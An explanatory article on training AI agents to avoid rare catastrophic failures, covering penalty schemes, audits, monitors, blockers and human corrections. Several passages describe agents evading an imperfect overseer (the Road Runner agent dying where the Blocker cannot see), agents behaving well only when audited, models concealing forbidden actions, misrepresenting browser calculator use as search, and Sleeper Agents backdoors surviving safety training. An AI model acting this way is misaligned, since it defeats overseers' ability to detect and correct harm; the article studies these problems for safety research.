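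A language model's answer can consist of several actions, such as a search query followed by a reply. One remedy adds a penalty only when one of these actions has become less likely overall, and applies it only to the tokens responsible for the drop. On seven question-answering benchmarks, it improved average performance relative to GRPO by 45% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

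A rare harmful action at the end of a long agent session has the features that make displacement likely. Most of the session may be correct and closely resemble successful sessions, and the harmful action is unlikely by definition. But Deng and colleagues studied frequent wrong answers, so their results don't show how much damage an occasional large penalty would do.

### Locating the error

A more precise method would penalize only the steps that caused the failure. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) move toward this in *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, using simulated robots. If a robot drops a hammer and runs out of time trying to pick it up again, ordinary GRPO penalizes the attempts to recover as heavily as the drop.

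Zhao and colleagues prove that the algorithm can sometimes ignore later actions without biasing the average update. In the simplest case, failure is already certain, so no later action can change the outcome, and penalizing those actions only adds noise. Dense reinforcement learning similarly removed uncritical driving steps from the training data.

A vision-language model trained on annotated videos, including 1,024 failed attempts, identifies the last visible error from which the robot did not recover. The algorithm drops the penalty after that point. Across seven tasks, robots trained this way had a higher average success rate than those trained with ordinary GRPO. In tests on two of the tasks, the method also did better than cutting off the penalty at a random point or weakening it throughout.

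The proof covers only rules based on what has happened so far. The vision-language model uses the complete video, so the method may be somewhat biased. The method also still penalizes everything before the error. It would not penalize attempts to retrieve a hammer after it was dropped, but it would penalize the correct searches that came before the wrong answers in Deng and colleagues' study.

### Reusing failures and prompts

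Another approach generates more training data from each failure. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that call software tools. When a call fails, the algorithm adds an error message to the transcript and uses the extended transcript as a new prompt. The model then writes several attempts to recover, which form a new GRPO group. The outcomes of these attempts usually vary more than those of the original answers, so the new group is more likely to provide a useful training signal.

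On a benchmark of multi-step tool use, FISSION-GRPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's overall accuracy from 42.75% with GRPO to 46.75%, and its rate of recovery from errors by 5.7 percentage points. The algorithm turns one failure into a group of examples, which is appealing when failures are rare. However, the model learns what to do after a mistake, which doesn't help if the mistake is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file. The algorithm also uses the newest errors first to keep the data close to the current policy, so if common errors keep arriving, an old and unusual one may never be used.

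*Prompt replay* (2026) stores prompts without their answers, so the current model always writes new answers. It favours prompts with the strongest expected learning signal. With replay, training had far fewer uniform groups and reached high accuracy sooner, but the final result was about the same.

Replaying a prompt doesn't necessarily reproduce a rare failure. If the model gives a harmful answer to a prompt 1% of the time, a new group of 16 answers has only a 15% chance of containing one. The selection rule may also skip such prompts, because the expected signal is strongest when about half of the answers succeed. Storing the harmful answer would keep it in the training data, but the algorithm would then have to correct for the difference between the old policy and the new one.

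### What on-policy training preserves

After training removes a rare failure, the model has to keep what it learned while training on other tasks. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning preserves a model's existing abilities better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on a fixed set of example answers.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. When both methods performed equally well on the new task, GRPO reduced performance on older tasks much less. The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on the new task. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition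 experiment and 71% in the language-model experiments.

Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to on-policy data. GRPO trains on answers the model already gives with some probability, so it tends to find a solution close to the original model. Training on supervised examples can move the model much further from the original. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

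Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their tests for forgetting included safe behaviour on two datasets. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most cases, which supports on-policy data as the explanation. Models also forgot much less during supervised training when they wrote new examples for themselves at the start of each pass through the data.

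They also found an exception in a simplified model. When the original policy had a single peak, on-policy learning caused slightly more forgetting than supervised learning. It caused less when the policy had separate peaks for old knowledge and the new task, which they consider closer to a real language model.

These results are compatible with the forgetting of catastrophes in Pong. They compare two training methods on abilities that the model uses often, and average accuracy is a poor measure of rare events. Suppose a harmful behaviour rises from 1 in 10,000 answers to 1 in 1,000. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.0007, so the divergence can be small even when a rare harm becomes ten times as common.

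Training that stays close to the original model may also preserve its faults. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and the behaviour survived later safety training that did not include the trigger.

### Measured rates of rare misbehaviour

Few published studies measure a harmful behaviour rarer than 1 in 1,000 in the same way before and after reinforcement learning. The most detailed public figures come from OpenAI and compare successive models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write another. An automated grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team repeated the measurement on real conversations.

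OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyses about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. Its predictions had a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Comparisons of such low rates before and after training therefore need nearly identical test conditions, or the change in conditions may outweigh the effect of training.

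According to OpenAI, the method can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a million samples. OpenAI therefore still uses adversarial tests for rare, severe risks. The figures also don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because successive models differ in many other ways.

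Anthropic published figures for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Overview*, part of a set of public notes on the model's system card, puts the rate of destructive actions at 0.8%, down from 25% two model generations earlier. *Section 4a*, from the same notes, reports that in fewer than 0.001% of interactions, the model took forbidden actions and then tried to conceal them. The most severe incidents involved versions that had not yet received the most effective training changes. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* and Anthropic's risk report both describe apparent concealment only in earlier versions.

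At a rate of 0.8%, about one in eight GRPO groups of 16 samples would contain a destructive action, while at 0.001%, only one in 6,250 would contain a concealed violation. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate of concealed violations had fallen below 0.001% would take about 300,000 interactions without a violation, and showing a further tenfold reduction would take about three million. The result would hold only if reviewers could detect every concealed violation.

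## Learning from oversight flags and occasional feedback

The methods described so far mostly assume that a failure enters the training data with its true reward. But often someone first has to notice the failure, and reviewers and monitors cover only part of what an agent does. A *flag* is a mark from a human or automated overseer that a transition or episode was unacceptable. Flags can be scarce even when failures are common, and many may be wrong.

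Training can use a flag in four ways, and designers often combine them.

| Use of the flag | What it teaches or does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | Makes the flagged behaviour less likely | Anything the overseer doesn't flag, and the harm has already happened |
| Blocked action | Prevents the harm | Without a penalty, gives the agent no reason to stop trying |
| Example for a classifier | Supplies labels for episodes nobody reviewed | Kinds of failure that are absent from the examples |
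| Correction to imitate | Shows what to do instead | Anything better than the person's own solution |

### Most flags can be false alarms

Suppose one episode in 10,000 is bad, and a monitor catches 99% of bad episodes but also flags 1% of good ones. The table gives the calculated result for a million episodes.

| | Episodes | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 100 | 99 |
| Good | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only about 1% of the flags are right. If every flag brings a penalty, 99% of the penalties fall on acceptable behaviour.

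How much this matters depends on how the false alarms are distributed. If they are random, the average update still discourages bad episodes, because they are 99 times as likely as acceptable ones to be flagged, but the false alarms add a lot of noise. If they cluster on one acceptable kind of behaviour, such as a language model's answers about medicines, training suppresses that behaviour.

Random false alarms also do harm when the agent has an option that is never flagged. Suppose useful work earns +1, doing nothing earns 0 and each flag carries a penalty of 10,000. If useful work draws about one flag per 100 episodes, nearly all of them false alarms, it loses about 100 per episode on average, so the agent learns to do nothing. A penalty below about 100 would avoid this, but it would understate a real loss of 10,000 by a factor of about 100 or more. In GRPO, the size of the penalty doesn't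 affect the update, but a false alarm in an otherwise uniform group still counts as much as a real failure.

Successful training makes the flags less reliable. If bad episodes become ten times rarer and the monitor stays the same, only one flag in 1,000 marks a bad episode.

People can check each flag before it becomes a penalty. They would find one bad episode in about 100 flags, compared with one in 10,000 episodes chosen at random. A second monitor with the same error rates would also help. If the two made their mistakes independently, about half the episodes both flagged would be bad. But monitors built from similar models are likely to make similar mistakes.

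### Auditing a random sample

Random audits avoid the monitor's errors but miss most failures. If auditors check 1% of the same million episodes, they find one of the 100 bad ones on average. As in the earlier example of audited trials, giving each audited episode a weight of 100 makes the estimated number of bad episodes correct on average, while treating unaudited episodes as safe makes it far too low. A single weighted estimate can still be far off, because it is always a multiple of 100 and has a 37% chance of being zero. Weighting also can't reveal which unaudited episodes were bad.

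Auditors can combine the two methods by checking every flagged episode and a random 1% of the rest. This takes about 20,000 audits and finds 99 of the 100 bad episodes. The remaining one gets a weight of 100 if the random audit finds it. Auditing this way adds a typical error of about 10 episodes to the estimate, compared with about 70 for the same number of audits spread randomly over 2% of all episodes.

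The weights are correct only if audits are random and their rate is known. If the agent can tell when auditors are watching, it can learn to behave well only at those times. Auditors can check only the situations the agent reaches. Li and colleagues use the term *audit blind spots* for situations that a new policy would often visit but the logs rarely contain. Their test runs can reach a blind spot only through steps the environment allows, so after each round their method updates its estimate of how the environment behaves and plans the next runs.

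### Blocking actions before they happen

A monitor can also intervene before an action takes effect, but this changes which action is best. Suppose a monitor recognizes 99% of the risky action's failures in time and substitutes the safe action. The risky action then gives a reward of +1 in 99.9% of trials, 0 when the monitor intervenes, and −10,000 once in 100,000 trials. Its average reward is about +0.9, so the agent should take it as long as the monitor is there. If someone removes the monitor, the average returns to about −9. Adding a penalty of 10,000 for each blocked attempt solves this problem, because the agent then learns a value of about −9 even though only 1% of the failures happen.

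*Trial without Error*, the 2017 study of human intervention by Saunders and colleagues, combined blocking with a penalty in three Atari games. The scheme works as follows:

1. A person watches every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty.
2. A neural network called the Blocker learns to imitate the person's decisions. The designers set its threshold low enough to catch every known catastrophe, even if it also blocks some safe actions.
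3. The Blocker takes over from the person, the game returns to full speed, and training continues for 12 to 24 hours.

In Pong, a catastrophe meant entering the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it meant shooting one's own defensive barriers. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game, while agents trained with the oversight scheme caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also worked on other agents, including one that had earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker has to stay in place permanently, because the Pong agent kept attempting the forbidden move after it had mastered the game.

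In Road Runner, a catastrophe meant losing a life on the first level. These deaths happened in more varied ways, and the scheme reduced their rate from one per 200 frames to one per 10,000.

An early version of the Road Runner Blocker failed. By dying at the right moment, the agent could repeat part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker didn't detect the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The team spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker. The average death rate then fell by a factor of 20, from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

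In these experiments, a person could prevent every catastrophe at the last moment without being good at the game. An overseer would need to understand the game much better to block a mistake that makes failure unavoidable hundreds of frames later.

### The cost of labelling rare catastrophes

*Trial without Error* also gives a formula for the human time needed to train a Blocker:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

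In Pong, training the Blocker required 120 catastrophic examples. A person took 0.8 seconds per observation, and one observation in 166 was catastrophic, so collecting the examples took a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was catastrophic. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take 110 days of continuous watching, or more than 300 eight-hour working days.

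The examples therefore take the least human effort to collect while the agent is still incompetent, which is also when blocking is most necessary. Collecting them would take far more effort if the agent had already learned caution elsewhere. *Trial without Error* suggests using agents that seek out catastrophes early, with a person there to block them. It also suggests calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or enters unfamiliar territory. The system that decides when to call must not miss any new kind of catastrophe, and building such a system is as difficult as building a reliable Blocker.

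Random audits would be even slower. If one episode in 10,000 is bad and auditors check 1% of episodes, collecting 120 bad examples would take about 120 million episodes, and auditors would have to check 1.2 million of them.

### Avoiding the behaviour or avoiding the flag

The Road Runner agent switched from dying in ways that the Blocker detected to dying in a way that it missed. The same can happen whenever an agent trains against an imperfect overseer. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that reward models learn from human approval, so an agent can exploit the difference between what is good and what people rate as good. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discusses trip wires, which are vulnerabilities introduced deliberately to reveal when an agent tries to cheat, and warns that a capable agent might recognize and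 avoid them while still doing less obvious harm.

Flags can become rarer because the agent causes less harm or because it causes harm that the monitor misses. Suppose 99% of bad episodes take a form that the monitor always catches and 1% take a form that it always misses. If training eliminates the visible form and leaves the other unchanged, harm falls a hundredfold. If the agent instead switches from the visible form to the hidden one, harm doesn't fall at all. In both cases, the monitor stops finding bad episodes, and its catch rate drops from 99% to zero.

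Penalizing flagged behaviour can therefore reduce the behaviour, its visibility to the monitor, or both. The Road Runner result shows that evasion can happen without intent to deceive, because the agent only had to find a rewarding action that the Blocker let through. It doesn't show how often training against flags makes rare harms less visible to the monitor in current systems. Measuring that would require a check that plays no part in training, such as audits of unflagged episodes.

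### Predicting the missing labels

When reviewers label only a small share of episodes, the agent sees its reward only in those, but its performance in all episodes counts. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* calls this *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*. The simplest method is to learn only from the labelled episodes, but this is usually very slow. Alternatives include training a model to predict the missing rewards, letting the agent choose which episodes to have labelled, and using unlabelled episodes to learn how the environment works.

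The last of these can help with rare failures even if the predicted rewards are poor. If reviewers have labelled one crash, thousands of unlabelled episodes can show how often a skid leads to the position from which the car crashed. But they can't show that some other, unlabelled outcome is also a catastrophe.

A reward predictor has the same weakness as a monitor, because the agent can learn to exploit its errors. Random checks can correct for this. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, uses a *doubly robust* return, which starts from the predicted outcome Ŷ and adds a weighted correction if a reviewer has checked the true outcome Y:

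Ŷ + (checked / p) × (Y − Ŷ)

Here p is the probability of a check, and "checked" is 1 if the answer is checked and 0 otherwise. Suppose the predictor scores a wrong answer 0.9 when its true score is 0, and reviewers check 5% of answers. The wrong answer gets 0.9 if unchecked and 0.9 − 20 × 0.9 = −17.1 if checked. The average is 0, so the agent gains nothing on average from fooling the predictor.

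Wang trained a language model on arithmetic with an exploitable reward model. When the model trained on the predicted reward alone, its accuracy fell from 82% to 32%. With checks on 5% of answers, accuracy reached 98%, the same as with checks on every answer.

Wrong answers were common in this experiment. For a rare catastrophe, the corrected return is still right on average, but it can be extremely noisy. If the predictor predicts +1 for the risky action and auditors check 1% of trials, a checked failure gets a return of about −1,000,000 and the other 99% of failures get +1. The correction becomes small only if the predictor can already detect the failure.

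How much the agent learns also depends on what the reviewers label. In another of Wang's tasks, success depends on several hidden events, each of which the agent could have predicted from an earlier report. The agent can't tell from a label for the final outcome which prediction was wrong, but it can from an audit of a single event. With four hidden events, learning from outcomes alone took 87 times the resources of learning with audits of the events. This suggests that when a failure needs several causes, reviewers may teach the agent more by labelling each cause than by marking the whole episode as bad.

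### When the agent must pay to see its reward

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that receives a reward at every step but sees it only if it makes a query. Each query carries a penalty that lowers the agent's immediate payoff, but an agent that never queries learns nothing about its rewards. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) compares this problem to active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples people should label.

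In ordinary bandit problems, the worst-case loss compared with always choosing the best action grows like n^(1/2) over n steps, but with a query cost it grows like n^(2/3). A rough calculation explains the exponent. After m queries, the error in the estimated rewards is about 1/√m, which can add as much as n/√m to the loss over the remaining steps. The queries add an amount proportional to m, so the total is smallest when m is proportional to n^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the loss over a million steps is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

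Krueger and colleagues also point out that the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop permanently. If another query isn't worth making now, it won't be worth making later, because the agent will know no more and have less time to benefit. This is dangerous when failures are rare. An agent that queries 1,000 outcomes of the risky action has a 37% chance of seeing no failure. If it sees none and stops querying, it takes the risky action for the rest of the run, and the failures that follow can't change its estimate because it doesn't see them.

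*Monitored Markov decision processes* describe a wider range of cases. A separate process, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward, and the agent's actions can affect the monitor. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives the example of an agent in a corridor that can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but sees what a coin is worth only after pressing a button that carries a penalty. Many exploration methods assume that untested options are good and lower their estimates when the observed rewards are low. In this example, the agent never presses the button, so it never sees the rewards that would correct its estimates. It keeps assuming that both coins are valuable and goes to the nearer one.

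Parisi and colleagues instead send the agent to the state and action it has tried least, and do so less often as it gains experience. They prove that this finds the best policy as long as each reward can be observed under at least some conditions. But the method deliberately tries every action many times, including any catastrophic ones.

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human supervisors who are never available in the evening. If even one reward is never visible, nothing can guarantee that the agent finds the best policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the extreme case, in which no reward is ever visible, hopeless. Kazemipour and colleagues' algorithm first tries to observe each reward. It then assumes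 the lowest possible reward for any action whose reward it never observes, and plans accordingly. This is safer than treating unseen outcomes as harmless, but it also rules out good actions whose results nobody can see.

However, this pessimistic assumption doesn't protect against rare failures, because it applies only until the agent has seen one reward for the action. After a single +1 from the risky action, the algorithm uses the average of the observed rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty, which makes the action look even better. It makes no pessimistic assumption about outcomes the agent hasn't yet seen from that action.

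### Learning from human corrections

In robotics, a person often takes over when the robot is about to fail and then hands back control. The corrections give the learner actions to imitate, and the decision to step in is itself a flag. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses only the flag as a reward. The last step before an intervention gets −1 and every other step gets 0. The corrections go into the training data, but the robot doesn't have to copy them. Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard rather than to avoid such situations.

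They compared this method with HG-DAgger, which imitates the corrections, on several simulated tasks. The table gives the scores for rotating a pen with a robotic hand, on a scale where an optimal expert scores 100. The simulated supervisors varied in skill at the task. With informed timing, the supervisors stepped in when their own action would have been clearly better than the robot's.

| Supervisor's own skill | RLIF, informed timing | RLIF, random timing | HG-DAgger |
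|---|---|---|---|
| About 90% | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40% | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10% | 64 | 28 | 29 |

With good timing, even a supervisor who could barely do the task taught the robot to do it fairly well. With random timing, the method did no better than HG-DAgger at any level of supervisor skill. When a real person used the method to supervise a real robot, the robot learned in 20 minutes to insert a peg with a 100% success rate.

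Later work found that real people time their interventions differently. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot. The supervisors tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, not immediately after a bad action, and their corrections were often worse than what the robot eventually learned. In a further test with four people, RLIF failed to learn within the available time, possibly because people react with a delay, so the penalty falls on a later step than the one that caused the problem.

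Teegavarapu and colleagues reward human corrections instead of penalizing the actions that led to them. With an ordinary critic, this reward can also raise the estimated value of the mistake that led to the correction. If the bonus is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.99, the mistake's estimated value rises by about 0.5, and the robot may learn to make mistakes in order to be corrected. They avoid this by using two critics. One ignores the bonus and estimates what follows each action, and the other adds the bonus only to the correction itself. This method had success rates 10 to 50% higher than the methods it was compared with and needed about 30% less human effort.

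Another approach is for the robot to copy people only where they act consistently. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, estimate how much people's actions vary in each state. The robot must stay close to the average human action where the variation is small, but can follow its own value estimates where the variation is large. Their method reached a 90% success rate in at most half the time a leading earlier method needed. For a rare emergency, there may be too few corrections to estimate the variation, and people can be consistently wrong. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses interventions as reference signals that directly shape the policy's updates, and criticizes earlier systems for treating them mainly as extra replay data or as behaviour to imitate.

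In all these robot experiments, people stepped in often and a failed attempt did little harm. The experiments show how a robot can learn efficiently from frequent corrections, but they don't test whether it would learn from a single intervention that prevented a disaster, or retain what it learned.

### Whether feedback comes in time

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, distinguishes low-stakes from high-stakes settings in *low stakes alignment*. In a low-stakes setting, a few decisions never matter much, so overseers can keep collecting feedback and retraining the system before its mistakes add up to serious harm. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can do unacceptable harm before anyone can correct the system. Christiano uses the low-stakes case to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of making a system follow it reliably.

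Whether a setting is low-stakes depends on the oversight as well as the task. If auditors check a random 1% of episodes, the first failure they find is, on average, the 100th to happen. If failures are rarer, the 100th takes longer to arrive, but the average is still 100. If the failure rate is one in 10,000 and retraining takes another million episodes, about 100 more failures happen before the corrected system is ready. If each failure loses 1 unit of value, the total loss of 200 is small compared with the value of the millions of good episodes. If each loses 10,000 units, the total is two million. Auditing every episode would remove almost all of the first 100 failures but none of the second 100, unless the overseers also stopped the system while it was retraining.

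Penalties and labels come after a failure, so they can't prevent the first one. An overseer can prevent it by blocking the agent's action or taking over, but only if they recognize the danger in time. Having a person check every action is rarely practical. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* notes that an agent may take too many exploratory actions, or take them too quickly, for people to judge. The agent then has to decide which actions are risky enough to ask about, and it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.
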